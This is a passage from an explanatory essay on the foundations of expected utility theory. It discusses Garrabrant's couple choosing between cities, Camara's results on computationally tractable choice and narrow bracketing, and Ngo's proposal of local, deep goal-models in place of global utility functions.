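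If the traveller's goals favour Brittany and her preferences over trips favour the cottage, she could likewise prefer a coin toss to either holiday, because the toss gives each level a chance of being satisfied.

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his description:

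| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Without California, the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities is 0.12 for Atlanta and 0.16 for Boston, so the couple would choose Boston. When California is likely, they still need a plan in case Bob does not get the job. Planning on Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 0.44 and Bob 0.84, for a product of about 0.37. Planning on Boston gives them 0.40 and 0.88, for about 0.35. They should therefore plan on Atlanta, although the independence axiom requires them to rank the two cities as they would without California.

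A critic might try to exploit the couple by offering, after Bob fails to get the job, to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse. Bob accepted Atlanta because he stood to gain so much from California, and they keep to the plan even though California is no longer possible. Garrabrant thinks it also makes sense for one person to treat her different kinds of preferences this way.

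The couple avoid the loss by letting a possibility that no longer exists affect their choice. They then have to decide which past possibilities should count. With the utilities in the table, they would plan on Atlanta only if the chance of the California job were above 25 per cent. If the chance was 10 per cent before Bob applied, they would have agreed on Boston then. Garrabrant suggests that people who made no plan should do what they would have agreed to in advance, but this does not determine how far in advance the imagined agreement should be.

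### Limits on computation

Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Camara works out what this implies for expected utility. He considers an agent who makes many decisions at once, such as a shopper deciding which of hundreds of products to buy. With 30 decisions and two options for each, there are over a billion combinations. An agent who considers each decision separately has only 60 options to evaluate.

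Camara calls choices tractable if a computer could make them in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. His first theorem concerns agents for whom the decisions are interchangeable, like an investor who does not care which asset her income comes from. If such an agent makes tractable choices and always maximises expected utility, her utility function must be a sum with one term for each decision. She can then make each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. The theorem assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

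This is a severe restriction. If the investor cares only about her total income, her utility can be a sum of this kind only if it increases linearly with income. So either she is indifferent to risk or she sometimes fails to maximise expected utility.

When decisions are not interchangeable, Camara allows some interaction between them, under a stronger conjecture. For example, someone's choices of sunscreen and winter coat may both depend on where she lives. She can work out what she would buy in each place and then choose the place. This stays tractable if there are not too many links between decisions. Ke and Zhang's model treats evaluating branches separately as part of a person's preferences, but Camara's results suggest that people may also do it to save effort.

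Evaluating choices separately can conflict with evaluating them together. In Camara's example, a shopper chooses one ticket for each of two fruits. A single coin flip decides both tickets, and she chooses heads or tails for each. She can eat only one fruit before they spoil. If she chooses heads for one fruit and tails for the other, she is sure to get one fruit, which is worth 1. But if she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good, so she may choose heads for both and get an expected payoff of only 0.5. Choosing each ticket at random would give her 0.75 on average.

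Two tickets are easy to compare, but the problem becomes serious when there are many decisions. Camara proves, again under a conjecture about computation, that for many objectives no tractable method that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible payoff, however small. Some tractable methods guarantee at least half of that payoff, but they violate the axioms, for instance by choosing at random. An agent with limited time may therefore do better by her own standards if she doesn't try to satisfy the axioms.

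Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* that limits on computation apply to people as well as computers. If someone could make intractable choices quickly, we could use her choices to solve problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Another objection is that his definition of tractability depends on the hardest cases. If a method takes a minute for 99 per cent of problems and a year for the rest, a sensible person would stop after a minute and accept a worse option in the hard cases. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but it is not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that the definition needs to be more flexible.

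His theorems concern how the amount of computation grows as problems get larger, and do not restrict what an agent can do in any particular choice. A lack of computing time therefore doesn't explain the conflict of the traveller with a cottage and a trip to Brittany.

### Goals without a global utility function

Ngo's *On Goal-Models* proposes a larger change. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and in practice it usually depends on simple features, such as how much people consume. Ngo calls such functions global but shallow. A goal-model represents how the agent wants the world to be, just as a world-model represents how the agent thinks it is. It can describe the goal in great detail but may not apply to situations far from it, so Ngo calls it local but deep.

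An architect with a cathedral in mind knows how its parts should fit together. She may be unable to give a meaningful score for how far another cathedral falls short, or to say whether she would take a 60 per cent chance of one design over an 80 per cent chance of another. She can still tell which changes would bring the building closer to her ideal. Ngo compares this to a rocket that keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side.

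Steering works best near the goal. A chief executive can try to keep her company growing steadily, but a school student who wants to become one has to choose between plans by their chance of success, which looks like a return to expected utility at the higher level. Ngo suggests that people's identities, such as "I'm a good person", provide the criteria for such choices, and that people choose the goals and plans that best fit those identities. On this view, the highest level also works by steering, because people keep adjusting their lives to maintain an identity.

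A comment on the post describes how several levels could work together. Someone who wants to see her family decides to go to Chicago, then decides to book a flight, and then works out the details of the booking. Information also flows upwards, so trouble with the booking may make her reconsider the trip. In this account, disagreement between levels is a normal part of planning, and she can settle it where it arises without first ranking every possible outcome.

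Ngo describes the idea as inchoate and says he does not know exactly what a world-model is. Another comment gives a working example, a program that learns to predict how Atari games unfold and then chooses the actions it would predict for a game that the player wins. The program has no utility function and performs reasonably well, but it does not reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win.

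Without utilities for outcomes far from the goal, it is also harder to measure the loss from a conflict. If the traveller has only a detailed picture of an ideal holiday, she may be able to tell that the cottage is closer to that ideal than Brittany is, but she can't infer from this whether the difference is worth €10.
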